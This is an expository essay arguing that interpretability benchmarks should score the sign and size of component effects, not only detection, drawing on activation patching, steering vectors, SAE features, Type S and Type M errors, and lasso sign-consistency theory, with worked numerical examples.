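# Scoring interpretability methods on the direction and size of effects, not only on detection

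## Three things an interpretability method can get wrong

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training sets the network's internal numbers, of which a large language model has billions, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one. Researchers therefore pick a behaviour, such as naming the right city or lying to a user, and look for the parts of the network or its input that the behaviour depends on.

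The part may be a component, meaning something inside the network that a researcher can change on its own: an attention head (a unit that carries information from one word of the text to another), a neuron, or an edge between two components. It may also be an internal direction, which is a pattern spread across many neurons, or a piece of the input, such as one word of a prompt. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.

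A finding about any of these parts can contain three claims: that the part affects the behaviour, whether it promotes or suppresses it, and how large the effect is. A part's effect is the change in a chosen output measure when a researcher changes the part in a stated way, and it has a sign and a size. Detection means telling parts that have an effect from parts that have none, whatever the sign. A sign error means reporting that a part promotes a behaviour it suppresses, or the reverse. A size error means reporting an effect much larger or smaller than the true one.

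### How researchers measure effects

Activation patching replaces a component's activation (the numbers it computes while processing an input) with its value on another input, and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every component of interest gives a signed number for each. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for instance, defines an attention head's effect as the probability of the expected word with a transplanted activation minus its probability without one, averaged over prompts.

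A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to promote or suppress a concept in its output, and a coefficient sets how strongly they add it. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation on examples that do not show a behaviour from the average on examples that do. The direction can also serve as a detector, because projecting a new example's activations onto it yields a score. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, test each of their steering directions in both roles.

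A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that decomposes a model's activations into many learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. In the standard protocol described in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then steer with it at one typical strength to check the label. Reading the texts shows when the feature is active, but only steering shows how it affects the output.

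### Ten components, worked by hand

A common score for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every positive case is paired with every negative one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters. Bajwa and Poesio choose AUROC partly because their detectors produce scores on different scales, so no single cut-off would be fair to all of them.

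Suppose four of ten components affect some behaviour score and the other six do not. A component's effect is how much the score falls when a researcher removes that component, so a positive effect means the component promotes the behaviour.

| Component | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
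| 5 to 10 | 0 | within 0.2 of 0 | within 0.2 of 0 |

We rank the components by absolute score, treating the four with effects as the positive cases. Under both methods, the smallest absolute score among those four is 0.6, and no component without an effect has an absolute score above 0.2. Both methods therefore rank the component with an effect higher in all 24 pairs of one with and one without, and both have an AUROC of 1.0, even though A gets four signs right and B gets only two.

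Keeping the signs in the ranking does not help. Method A makes no important mistakes and method B reverses half the signs, yet both get an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Under A, components 1 and 2 rank above all six zeros and components 3 and 4 rank below them, so a nonzero component outranks a zero in 12 of the 24 pairs. Under B, components 2 and 3 rank above the zeros and components 1 and 4 rank below them, which gives the same count.

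A different choice of positive cases would give the two methods different AUROCs. If the task is to find only the promoting components, components 1 and 2 are positive and the other eight are negative. Method A then scores 1.0, while Method B scores 0.44 because it ranks the positive component higher in 7 of the 16 pairs. So AUROC can reflect direction if the benchmark's designer builds direction into the labels, but it still cannot reflect size. Multiplying all of Method A's scores by five would change component 1's score from +2.1 to +10.5, but the order would stay the same, and so would every AUROC above.

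The difference matters when someone acts on the scores. Suppose effects add up, and an engineer who wants to reduce the behaviour removes every component with a clearly positive score. Using A's scores, the engineer removes components 1 and 2, and the behaviour score falls by 3.0. Using B's scores, the engineer removes components 2 and 3, which takes away 1.0 of promotion and 1.5 of suppression, so the behaviour score rises by 0.5.

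A single overall measure of numerical error would not be enough either. Over the four components with effects, the average error is 0.1 for A, 1.8 for B, and 5.0 for A with its scores multiplied by five. B therefore beats the inflated version of A, although the inflated version would still lead the engineer to remove the right components.

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 small networks by hand so that each detects a known chemical group in a molecule, so they know exactly which atoms each network uses. They grade explanation methods by AUROC on molecules that contain the group, and they caution that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the relevant atoms from the rest. AUROC does not measure whether the atoms' scores are calibrated or how wide the margin is. They consider wrong ranking the more fundamental failure, which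 is reasonable for their task because the ground truth records only whether an atom belongs to the group.

Counting correct signs is easy, but the count can mislead when most effects share a sign or are close to zero. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a rule that correctly predicted the sign of a patching effect in 73 of 82 cases, or 89 percent. Since 55 of the 82 true effects were negative, always predicting "negative" would have been correct 67 percent of the time, so the paper adds a balanced score. It also warns that effects close to zero need checks for numerical stability. The six zeros in the ten-component example have no sign, so a sign score should leave them out.

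### What fixes the meaning of a sign

The statement "this head has an effect of +2.0" is incomplete without a description of how the effect was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, the site to patch and a numerical measure of the output. To compare a reported sign with a true one, a benchmark has to use the same intervention, output measure, comparison input and way of averaging over inputs for both. Changing any of these can reverse the sign even when the method makes no error.

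A claim about the direction of an effect has to say whether the part was removed or amplified, because the two interventions often don't have opposite effects. If a part promotes a behaviour, removing it should lower the output measure and adding more of it should raise it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct with an SAE feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the feature cut this to 3.1 percent, as expected from the label, but strongly amplifying it cut the rate to zero. With amplification at half that strength, the rate was 34.4 percent and the model switched to a contemplative, philosophical voice. Much of the amplified text was repetitive (only 12 of 96 answers at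 half strength passed a check for intact wording), so degraded output may account for some of the fall. Still, a person who only suppressed the feature would conclude that it promotes disclaimers, and a person who only amplified it would conclude that it suppresses them.

Different ways of removing a component can also give different results. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compare a head's direct effect (how far its own output pushes towards the correct next word) with what happens when they remove the head. Later parts of the model often compensate for the removal. In their illustration, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, because other parts make up 0.3. On some text the compensation exceeds the loss, so the model does better without a head that was pushing towards the correct word.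 The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, overwriting the output with zeros could raise the correct word's score even where the head's direct effect was positive.

The output measure is the simplest source of reversals. Researchers may track a score that rises as the model improves or a loss that falls, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that switching from one to the other flips the sign of every effect. Other cases are harder to spot. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the model's score for the right answer, "Mary". In the corrupted run, the right answer already had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it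 by more than 0.03. Measured by probability, one of the two heads scored −0.022, which was too small to distinguish from noise. The difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) has no such floor, and measuring it revealed both heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference overall, but they point out that a patch that merely damages the model can raise it by lowering the wrong answer's logit. The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. By their account, adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

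Two sensible measures can even disagree about the direction of an effect in one experiment. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions, one of their directions made the model less inclined to judge a transcript sycophantic, with an effect of −0.92 on a scale where +1 is the full gap between honest and sycophantic transcripts. The same direction at the same strength raised the sycophancy of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, as rated by another language model. The replies also lost much of their coherence, and no one checked the rater against humans. Even so, the claim that this direction promotes sycophancy is true or false here depending on whether it refers to the model's judgements of transcripts or to its own replies.

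The comparison input is the other text, or the noise, against which a researcher measures the change. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the word. With noise, one early head appeared to harm the model's performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. This anomaly did not appear with the swapped name. Zhang and Nanda call the noise result a detection "in the wrong direction". They suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behavior because it was unlike anything in training, and the head's attention pattern under noise fits that explanation.

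Averaging over inputs can hide a reversal in the direction of an effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told a model not to use a certain word, then patched in late-layer activations from a run without the ban. The patch raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 0.15 on prompts where it had disobeyed. Rana sorted the prompts by outcome, which itself creates some of the contrast, but an average over all the prompts could be positive, negative or near zero depending on the share of failures.

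Automated searches for circuits usually average this way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the procedure as averaging each edge's score over many samples and keeping the edges with the largest absolute values. This drops any edge that promotes a behaviour on half the samples and suppresses it equally on the rest, because its average is zero, and it selects the remaining edges without regard to their sign. In an example of what can result, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

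Once those four conditions are stated, a benchmark can check a sign. The question is whether benchmarks should score sign and size errors separately from detection, which measures such as AUROC capture. Statistical work on Type S errors (significant estimates with the wrong sign), Type M errors (significant estimates with an exaggerated size) and sign recovery in regression bears on when we can trust a procedure that finds real effects to get their direction and size right. Tests of input explanations, circuits, steering vectors and SAE features show whether interpretability methods that detect well also get direction and size right, and safety findings show how a reversed sign would change the conclusion.

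## Type S and Type M errors in statistics

The usual names for errors in statistics, Type I and Type II, cover only detection. In a significance test, a researcher assumes that the true effect is zero and calculates how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one. If the answer is less than 5 percent of the time, the researcher calls the estimate statistically significant. A Type I error is a significant result when the true effect is zero, and a Type II error is a non-significant result when the effect is real. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) gives the example of a significant result that exaggerates a real effect by 550 percent, which is neither a Type I nor a Type II error.

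Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000) proposed a different framework in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*. They objected that assuming a zero difference "makes no sense in many applications". Two medical treatments, for instance, will almost never have exactly the same average result, so a researcher learns little by rejecting exact equality and still needs to find out which treatment is better. In their framework, a researcher comparing two quantities can confidently claim that the first is larger, confidently claim that the second is larger, or make no confident claim. A Type S error is a confident claim in the wrong direction.

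They calculated that up to 50 percent of confident claims from classical tests can have the wrong sign. The rate gets this high when the true difference is so small compared with the noise that a significant result is about equally likely to fall on either side of zero. For claims from 95 percent Bayesian intervals, the rate was at most 2.5 percent. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior (an assumed distribution of effect sizes), which pulls noisy estimates towards zero and leads to fewer confident claims. Gelman (2016) later stressed in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* that this protection depends on the prior, and that the error rates can be wrong if the true effects have a different distribution.

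The argument about zero applies fairly well to neural networks. Changing almost any component of a trained network shifts the output at least slightly, so whether a component "has an effect" often depends on the threshold researchers choose. The six exact zeros in the ten-component example were a simplification, although exact zeros are plausible in networks whose weights researchers set by hand.

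In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) added errors of size to errors of sign and showed how to calculate both for a particular study. They also argued that basic research needs to establish more than whether an effect exists, because in the human sciences a small effect can be positive in one population and negative in another, and the sign is often what tests a theory. Rana's forbidden-word experiment, where the same patch had opposite effects on two groups of prompts, suggests that the sign of an effect can also vary in language models.

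### Power, wrong signs and exaggeration

Suppose an estimate is normally distributed around a positive true effect D. Its standard deviation s, called the standard error, measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study. The estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Write a for D/s, and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chances of a significant result on each side of zero are then:

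P₊ = 1 − Φ(1.96 − a), for a significant positive estimate

P₋ = Φ(−1.96 − a), for a significant negative estimate

Power is the chance of any significant result, P₊ + P₋. The Type S rate is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign, P₋ / (P₊ + P₋).

The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by D. Gelman and Carlin found it by simulation, and van Zwet and Cator (2020) derived an exact formula in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. Measured in standard errors, the significant positive estimates contribute φ(1.96 − a) + a·P₊ to the average, where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The significant negative estimates contribute φ(1.96 + a) − a·P₋ once we drop their minus signs. Adding the two, dividing by power to average over significant results only, and dividing by a to compare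 with the true effect gives:

Exaggeration ratio = [φ(1.96 − a) + φ(1.96 + a) + a(P₊ − P₋)] / (a × power)

If the true effect is half as large as the standard error, then a = 0.5, P₊ is 0.072 and P₋ is 0.007. Power is therefore 0.079, and the Type S rate is about 9 percent. The numerator of the last formula is 0.189 and the denominator is 0.040, so the exaggeration ratio is about 4.8. In 1,000 repetitions of the study, about 72 would give a significant positive result, 7 a significant negative one and 921 nothing significant. Every significant estimate would be at least 3.9 times the true effect in absolute value, because the cut-off for significance is 1.96 standard errors.

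Researchers often plan studies to have 80 percent power, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. The significance cut-off is then 0.7 times the true effect, so accurate estimates can pass it. Gelman and Carlin put the Type S rate in this case at about one in a million and the exaggeration ratio at 1.12. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a study whose true effect is 0.5 standard errors would need about 31 times as much data to reach 2.8.

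| True effect in standard errors (a) | Power | Type S rate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 52% | 0.007% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.1 |

Sign errors decline much faster than size errors as power rises. Owen (2016), in *Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings*, found that sign errors were negligible above about 30 percent power, while significant estimates were still about 1.4 times too large on average at 50 percent power.

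Low power is common even in careful fields. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 randomised clinical trials and estimated a median power of 13 percent. They don't conclude that the trials were badly planned, since most trials aim for high power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller effect. At 13 percent power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average, while by the formulas above only about 2 percent have the wrong sign.

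### An example with births

Gelman and Carlin applied the method to a 2007 study by Kanazawa of 2,972 people in an American health survey. Each had been rated from 1 to 5 for attractiveness and later had at least one child. Among the most attractive parents, 56 percent of first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent in the other groups. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant (p = 0.015), which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points.

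Gelman and Carlin took the plausible size of the effect from other research. Factors such as parents' age, race and birth order usually shift the share of girls by less than 2 percentage points, and even poverty and famine shift it by no more than about 3. Because attractiveness ratings are also noisy, they expected a true difference well under 1 point, and they tried three values for it.

| Assumed true difference | Type S rate | Exaggeration ratio |
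|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46% | 77 |
| 0.3 points | about 40% | 25 |
| 1.0 points | 19% | 8 |

Even under the most generous assumption, nearly one in five significant results would have the wrong sign. They estimated that a researcher would need at least a million parents to study a difference of 0.1 points properly.

If a researcher took the study's own estimate of 8 points as the true effect, the formula would give a power of about 68 percent, and the design would look reasonable. But a small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study.

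### Comparing language systems

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied these calculations to language technology in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a field where researchers often run a new model and an old one on the same test questions and report the difference in accuracy. They imagined a test of 500 questions and a new model that is truly 2 percentage points more accurate. The two models agree on 90 percent of questions, only the new model is right on 6 percent, and only the old model is right on 4 percent.

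They simulated many such tests and checked each for significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where exactly one model is right. With 500 questions, power was about 25 percent, and the significant results overstated the improvement by a factor of 1.9, so a typical one would show a gain of nearly 4 points. With 2,000 questions, power rose to nearly 80 percent and the factor fell to 1.1. Sign errors would be rare in both cases, since a normal approximation gives a Type S rate of well under 1 percent even with 500 questions.

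The models they studied are long out of date, but some of the tests were clearly too small for the comparisons researchers made. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, a new model in 2020 needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the comparison to have 80 percent power. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points on this test. The simulation method is easy to reuse. A researcher assumes a true difference, generates artificial test results, and counts how many are significant and how many of those have the wrong sign. The researcher then calculates the average size of the significant differences.

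### The case against Type S and Type M errors

Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that both measures have limited use. Two of the co-authors, Toffalini and Altoè, had previously promoted them. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) recommended calculating them before and after a study.

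Their main objection to Type S errors is that ordinary error rates already cover them. If the true effect is barely above zero, a two-sided 5 percent test gives a significant result in each direction about 2.5 percent of the time. About half of the significant results therefore have the wrong sign. This 50 percent Type S rate sounds alarming, but a researcher who runs a separate test in each direction has already accepted a 2.5 percent risk of error in each. Assuming that the effect is not exactly zero excludes only one point from a continuous range and doesn't change these probabilities.

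Lakens and colleagues also distrust calculations made after a study is finished. A sceptic can nearly always assume a true effect small enough to make the sign look unreliable, so the calculation almost never proves the sceptic wrong. I think this objection is weaker for sex ratios at birth, which have a large literature, than for an effect nobody has measured before.

They propose instead choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the true effect exceeds it. For example, if aggression researchers consider correlations below 0.1 too small to matter, they should claim a positive effect only when the whole confidence interval lies above 0.1.

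Lakens and colleagues attribute Type M errors to selection. Estimates look inflated because researchers or journals drop the non-significant ones, and the average over all results would be right. They prefer to report the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, or to correct estimates with a model of the selection. They warn against dividing a published estimate by the exaggeration ratio, which some researchers have done. The ratio is an average over many possible results, and in their simulations this correction lowered large estimates a lot and small ones too little. They still consider the Type S and Type M measures useful for teaching and for warning readers about a study with low power.

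In a related criticism, Replication Index's blog post *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) argues that psychologists already run two directional tests in practice, because they infer an effect's direction from the sign of a significant result. If power means the chance of a significant result with the correct sign, then high power is enough to prevent sign errors. Card and colleagues define power this way, whereas Gelman and Carlin count significant results of either sign. The difference is small. At a = 0.5, power is 7.2 percent by the first definition and 7.9 percent by the second.

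Gelman has replied to both criticisms. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, which discusses an early version of the paper, Lakens (2025) questioned why Gelman recommended calculations he rarely used. Gelman answered that he seldom selects on significance in his own work, but that the calculations help people understand such selection and he still recommends using them regularly. He added that he was extending them to estimates that have not been selected for significance. He replied to Replication Index that he saw no errors in his work, only a preference for different methods.

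Supporters and critics of Type S and Type M calculations both accept the formulas and agree that small, noisy studies give misleading results. They disagree mostly about studies whose true effect is unknown. A benchmark can avoid this problem because its designer can measure each component's effect, rather than assume it, by intervening on the component over many inputs. The designer can then count how often a method gets the sign wrong. The measured effects also have standard errors, so the designer needs enough inputs to establish each sign.

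The advice to set a minimum effect size still applies. The sign of a component's effect is hard to measure and seldom matters when the effect is tiny, so a benchmark that scored it would mostly reward luck.

Van Zwet and Cator proved that, on average, estimates beyond a cut-off overstate the absolute size of the true effect, and that a higher cut-off increases the overstatement. Absolute sizes are inflated even with no cut-off, because an estimate that noise pushes across zero still has a positive absolute size. At a = 0.5, the average absolute estimate is about 1.8 times the true effect. Circuit searches apply a similar cut-off when they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. A benchmark that checked sizes only on those edges would tend to find inflation even in a method whose estimates are right on average, so it should also check the edges that the method left out.

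Shrinkage can reduce this inflation. In van Zwet and Cator's simplest model, true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the researcher multiplies each estimate by τ²/(s² + τ²). If τ equals the standard error s, this halves every estimate. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that a badly chosen prior can leave most of the inflation in place or make it worse. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so this correction can fix an estimate's size but not its direction. The lasso, which shrinks coefficients in a different way, gets signs right only under certain conditions.

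The criticism from Replication Index is the most serious one for a separate sign score. In the formulas above, power and the Type S rate both depend only on D/s. If sampling noise were the only source of error, a method that reliably detected effects would almost always get their signs right too, and a separate sign score would add little. The score is worth having only if methods also make sign errors for other reasons.

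### Sign errors that more data does not remove

A systematic error moves the centre of the estimates away from the true effect. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) lists many sources, including faulty measures, badly designed manipulations and false statistical assumptions, and notes that a Type I error rate covers none of them. In an exchange that Gelman (2018) published, Shira Mitchell similarly distinguished the bias from shrinkage, which falls as the sample grows, from the bias from confounding or non-random samples, which does not.

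Suppose the true effect is +1 but a flaw in the method subtracts 1.5, so the estimates centre on −0.5. With a standard error of 1, about 8 percent of estimates are significant, and 91 percent of those have the wrong sign. With 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the method detects a significant effect 99.9 percent of the time, but practically all of these estimates have the wrong sign and are about half the true size. A Type S calculation that assumed no bias would put the risk of a sign error at practically zero.

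Stricter significance tests do not help with this kind of error. For random errors, Owen proposes a useful rule: researchers declare that an effect exists at one significance level, but declare its sign only if the result also passes a stricter one. To keep sign errors below 1 percent of significant results in a 5 percent test, the stricter level is 0.1 percent. In the worst case, when the true effect is close to zero, 0.1 percent of studies pass the stricter test and half of those have the wrong sign. That is 0.05 percent of all studies, or one hundredth of the 5 percent that reach ordinary significance. In the biased example with the larger sample, however, about 96 percent of estimates would have the wrong sign and still pass the stricter test.

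Errors beyond sampling noise seem to be common in empirical economics, a field that reports standard errors carefully. *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics* (Schorfheide and You, 2025) used estimates from baseline studies to predict the results of validation studies, and found that the uncertainty researchers stated did not match how often the predictions held.

A likely example of a sign error in interpretability is the early attention head that seemed harmful when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise. If they are right about the cause, running more prompts would only have made the wrong sign look more certain.

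A benchmark designer can tell the two kinds of sign error apart by running a method on more inputs while keeping the intervention and the output measure fixed. Sign errors from sampling noise should then become rarer. If the method keeps giving the same wrong sign as its standard error shrinks, a larger sample will not correct the error, and users need a different method.

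## When the lasso gets signs right

The lasso is a form of linear regression for problems with many candidate variables, only a few of which are expected to matter. Like van Zwet and Cator's correction, it shrinks estimates towards zero. But when the candidates are correlated, it can also reverse the signs of their estimates, and a larger sample does not always help.

A linear regression predicts an outcome y by multiplying each variable by a coefficient and adding up the results. In interpretability, the variables might record which words of a prompt are present or how active each component is, and y might be the output measure. The lasso chooses the coefficients b₁, …, bₚ that minimise

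(1/2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

where n is the number of observations and λ is the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger λ pulls the estimates towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. The lasso "selects" the variables whose estimates are not zero.

If the variables are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the lasso penalty moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.5, an estimate of 2 becomes 1.5 and an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0. No estimate crosses zero, so shrinkage alone cannot reverse a sign, and reversals occur only when variables are correlated.

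### Signs, selection and prediction

In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) asked when the lasso is sign consistent, meaning that the probability that every estimate has the same sign as its true coefficient approaches 1 as the sample grows. Zero counts as its own sign, so if the true coefficients are (2, 3, 0), the estimates (0.1, 9, 0) have the right signs and (2, 3, 0.001) do not. The error in the second set is a false detection rather than a reversed direction, because the true coefficient is zero and has no direction.

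Sign consistency is stricter than finding the right variables, because a method could select exactly the variables that matter and still reverse some of their signs. Zhao and Yu chose the stricter standard partly to avoid dealing with such cases in a proof. They also argued that reversed signs can mislead anyone who reads the coefficients, so a method that produces them has hardly found the right model.

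Choosing the lasso's penalty for good prediction can lead it to select the wrong variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, considered a large set of variables that are all independent except for one correlated pair. To predict one member of the pair, a researcher needs only the other. Yet with the penalty that gives the best predictions on new data, the probability of selecting the wrong set of variables approaches 1 as the sample and the number of variables grow. That penalty is too small to keep out irrelevant variables, but the lasso can select correctly with a larger one. This matters in practice because researchers often choose λ by cross-validation, which picks the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

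### Two requirements for correct signs

The conditions for correct signs follow from what must be true at the lasso's minimum. Call the part of y that the estimates leave unexplained the residual. Raising a coefficient by a tiny amount t lowers the error term by t times the covariance between that variable and the residual. If the coefficient is already positive, the change also adds λt to the penalty. At the minimum, the gain and the cost must balance:

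- If a variable's estimate is positive, its covariance with the residual is exactly λ. If the estimate is negative, the covariance is −λ.
- If a variable's estimate is zero, its covariance with the residual lies between −λ and λ.

Now leave out noise and suppose that the lasso has found all the right signs. Let S be the set of variables with nonzero true coefficients and N the set of variables whose true coefficients are zero. Write β for the true coefficients of the variables in S, s for their signs and b for their estimates. Let C_SS be the matrix of covariances among the variables in S, and C_NS the covariances between N and S. The residual then comes only from shrinkage, and the rule for nonzero estimates gives

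C_SS (β − b) = λs, so b = β − λ C_SS⁻¹ s

These estimates must have the signs s we assumed, so each true coefficient must be large enough to keep its sign after the subtraction, which is the size requirement.

The variables in N must keep their estimates of zero, so their covariances with the residual, C_NS (β − b), must lie between −λ and λ. Substituting for β − b puts a λ on both sides, which cancels and leaves

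|C_NS C_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1, for every variable in N

To check the irrepresentable condition for one irrelevant variable, a researcher regresses that variable on the relevant ones, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of that relevant variable's effect on y, and adds up the products. The total must lie between −1 and 1, or strictly inside those limits if the data are noisy.

A small enough penalty always satisfies the size requirement. But the irrepresentable condition doesn't depend on λ or the sizes of the true coefficients, so if it fails, changing the penalty or increasing the effects won't fix it. More data won't help either, unless the correlations change.

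Several researchers reached this condition at about the same time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann called their version neighbourhood stability. Zhao and Yu gave the condition its usual name and proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for sign consistency. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, derived a necessary condition for correct selection.

*Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006; journal version 2009) calculates how many observations the lasso needs to recover the signs of coefficients. With p independent, normally distributed candidate variables, of which k have nonzero coefficients, the threshold is about 2k × ln(p − k) + k + 1 observations, or about 149 for 10 relevant variables among 1,000. In large problems, the lasso almost always recovers the signs above this threshold, provided the nonzero coefficients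 are not too small, and almost always fails below it.

If the irrepresentable condition fails and positive and negative noise are equally likely, the lasso gets all the signs right at most half the time, whatever the penalty. Wainwright proved this limit, and *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (Tardivel and Bogdan, 2018) derives a tighter one that depends on the penalty and the data. Without noise, the lasso never gets all the signs right when the condition fails.

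### Three correlated variables

Zhao and Yu give an example with three variables. Let x₁, x₂ and e be independent with variance 1, and let

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

The variance of x₃ is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, and its covariance with each of x₁ and x₂ is 2/3.

If the true coefficients are (2, 3, 0), the only irrelevant variable is x₃. Regressing it on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3. Both relevant variables have positive signs, so these add up to 4/3, which is above 1, and the irrepresentable condition fails.

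This happens because the lasso can reduce its total penalty by giving x₃ a positive coefficient. One unit of x₃ is roughly equivalent to two thirds of a unit of x₁ plus two thirds of a unit of x₂. Adding 1 to the coefficient of x₃ therefore adds λ to the penalty, but it allows the other two coefficients to fall by 2/3 each, which subtracts 4λ/3. The change also introduces a small error from e. Without noise, the estimates for any λ below 2/3 are (2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ), so the third is zero only if λ is zero.

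If the true coefficients are (−2, 3, 0), the total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 and the condition holds. A positive coefficient on x₃ would still let the coefficient of x₂ fall, but the coefficient of x₁ would have to become more negative by the same amount, so the exchange would not reduce the penalty. Zhao and Yu simulated both cases with 1,000 noisy observations. With (2, 3, 0), x₃ was the first variable the lasso selected as they lowered the penalty, and its estimate never returned to zero. With (−2, 3, 0), the lasso set the estimate for x₃ to zero at a suitable penalty. The correlations among the variables were the same in both cases, so whether the lasso can recover the signs of the coefficients depends partly on the true signs.

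To see how often the condition holds more generally, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. Some of their results were:

| Number of candidates | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| 32 | 83% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 256 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Random matrices only roughly approximate real data, and some kinds of correlation are harmless. For instance, the condition holds if every pair of candidates has the same positive correlation. But for arbitrary patterns of correlation, Zhao and Yu guarantee the condition only if every correlation is smaller than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, where k is the number of relevant variables. With ten relevant variables, that limit is only about 0.05.

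The condition also predicted the lasso's success in finite samples. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu generated 100 data designs, each with 32 candidate variables, 5 of them relevant, and checked whether any penalty gave the right signs. Such a penalty nearly always existed when the largest total for an irrelevant variable was below about 0.8, and hardly ever when it was above about 1.3.

### A real effect with the wrong sign

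In the case (2, 3, 0), the lasso's mistake is a false detection. A small change to the example produces a sign error. Let the true coefficients be (2, 3, −0.5), so that all three variables matter and x₃ lowers y. With no noise, the covariances with y are:

x₁: 2 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 1.67

x₂: 3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 2.67

x₃: 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 − 0.5 = 2.83

x₃ has a negative coefficient but the largest positive covariance with y, because it tends to be high when x₁ and x₂ are high. When the penalty is 2.75, only x₃'s covariance exceeds it, so the lasso selects x₃ alone and estimates its coefficient as 2.83 − 2.75 = +0.083. Solving the optimality conditions at other penalties gives the following estimates.

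| Penalty λ | x₁ (true +2) | x₂ (true +3) | x₃ (true −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1.85 | +2.85 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | +1.57 | +2.57 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| 2.75 | 0 | 0 | +0.083 |

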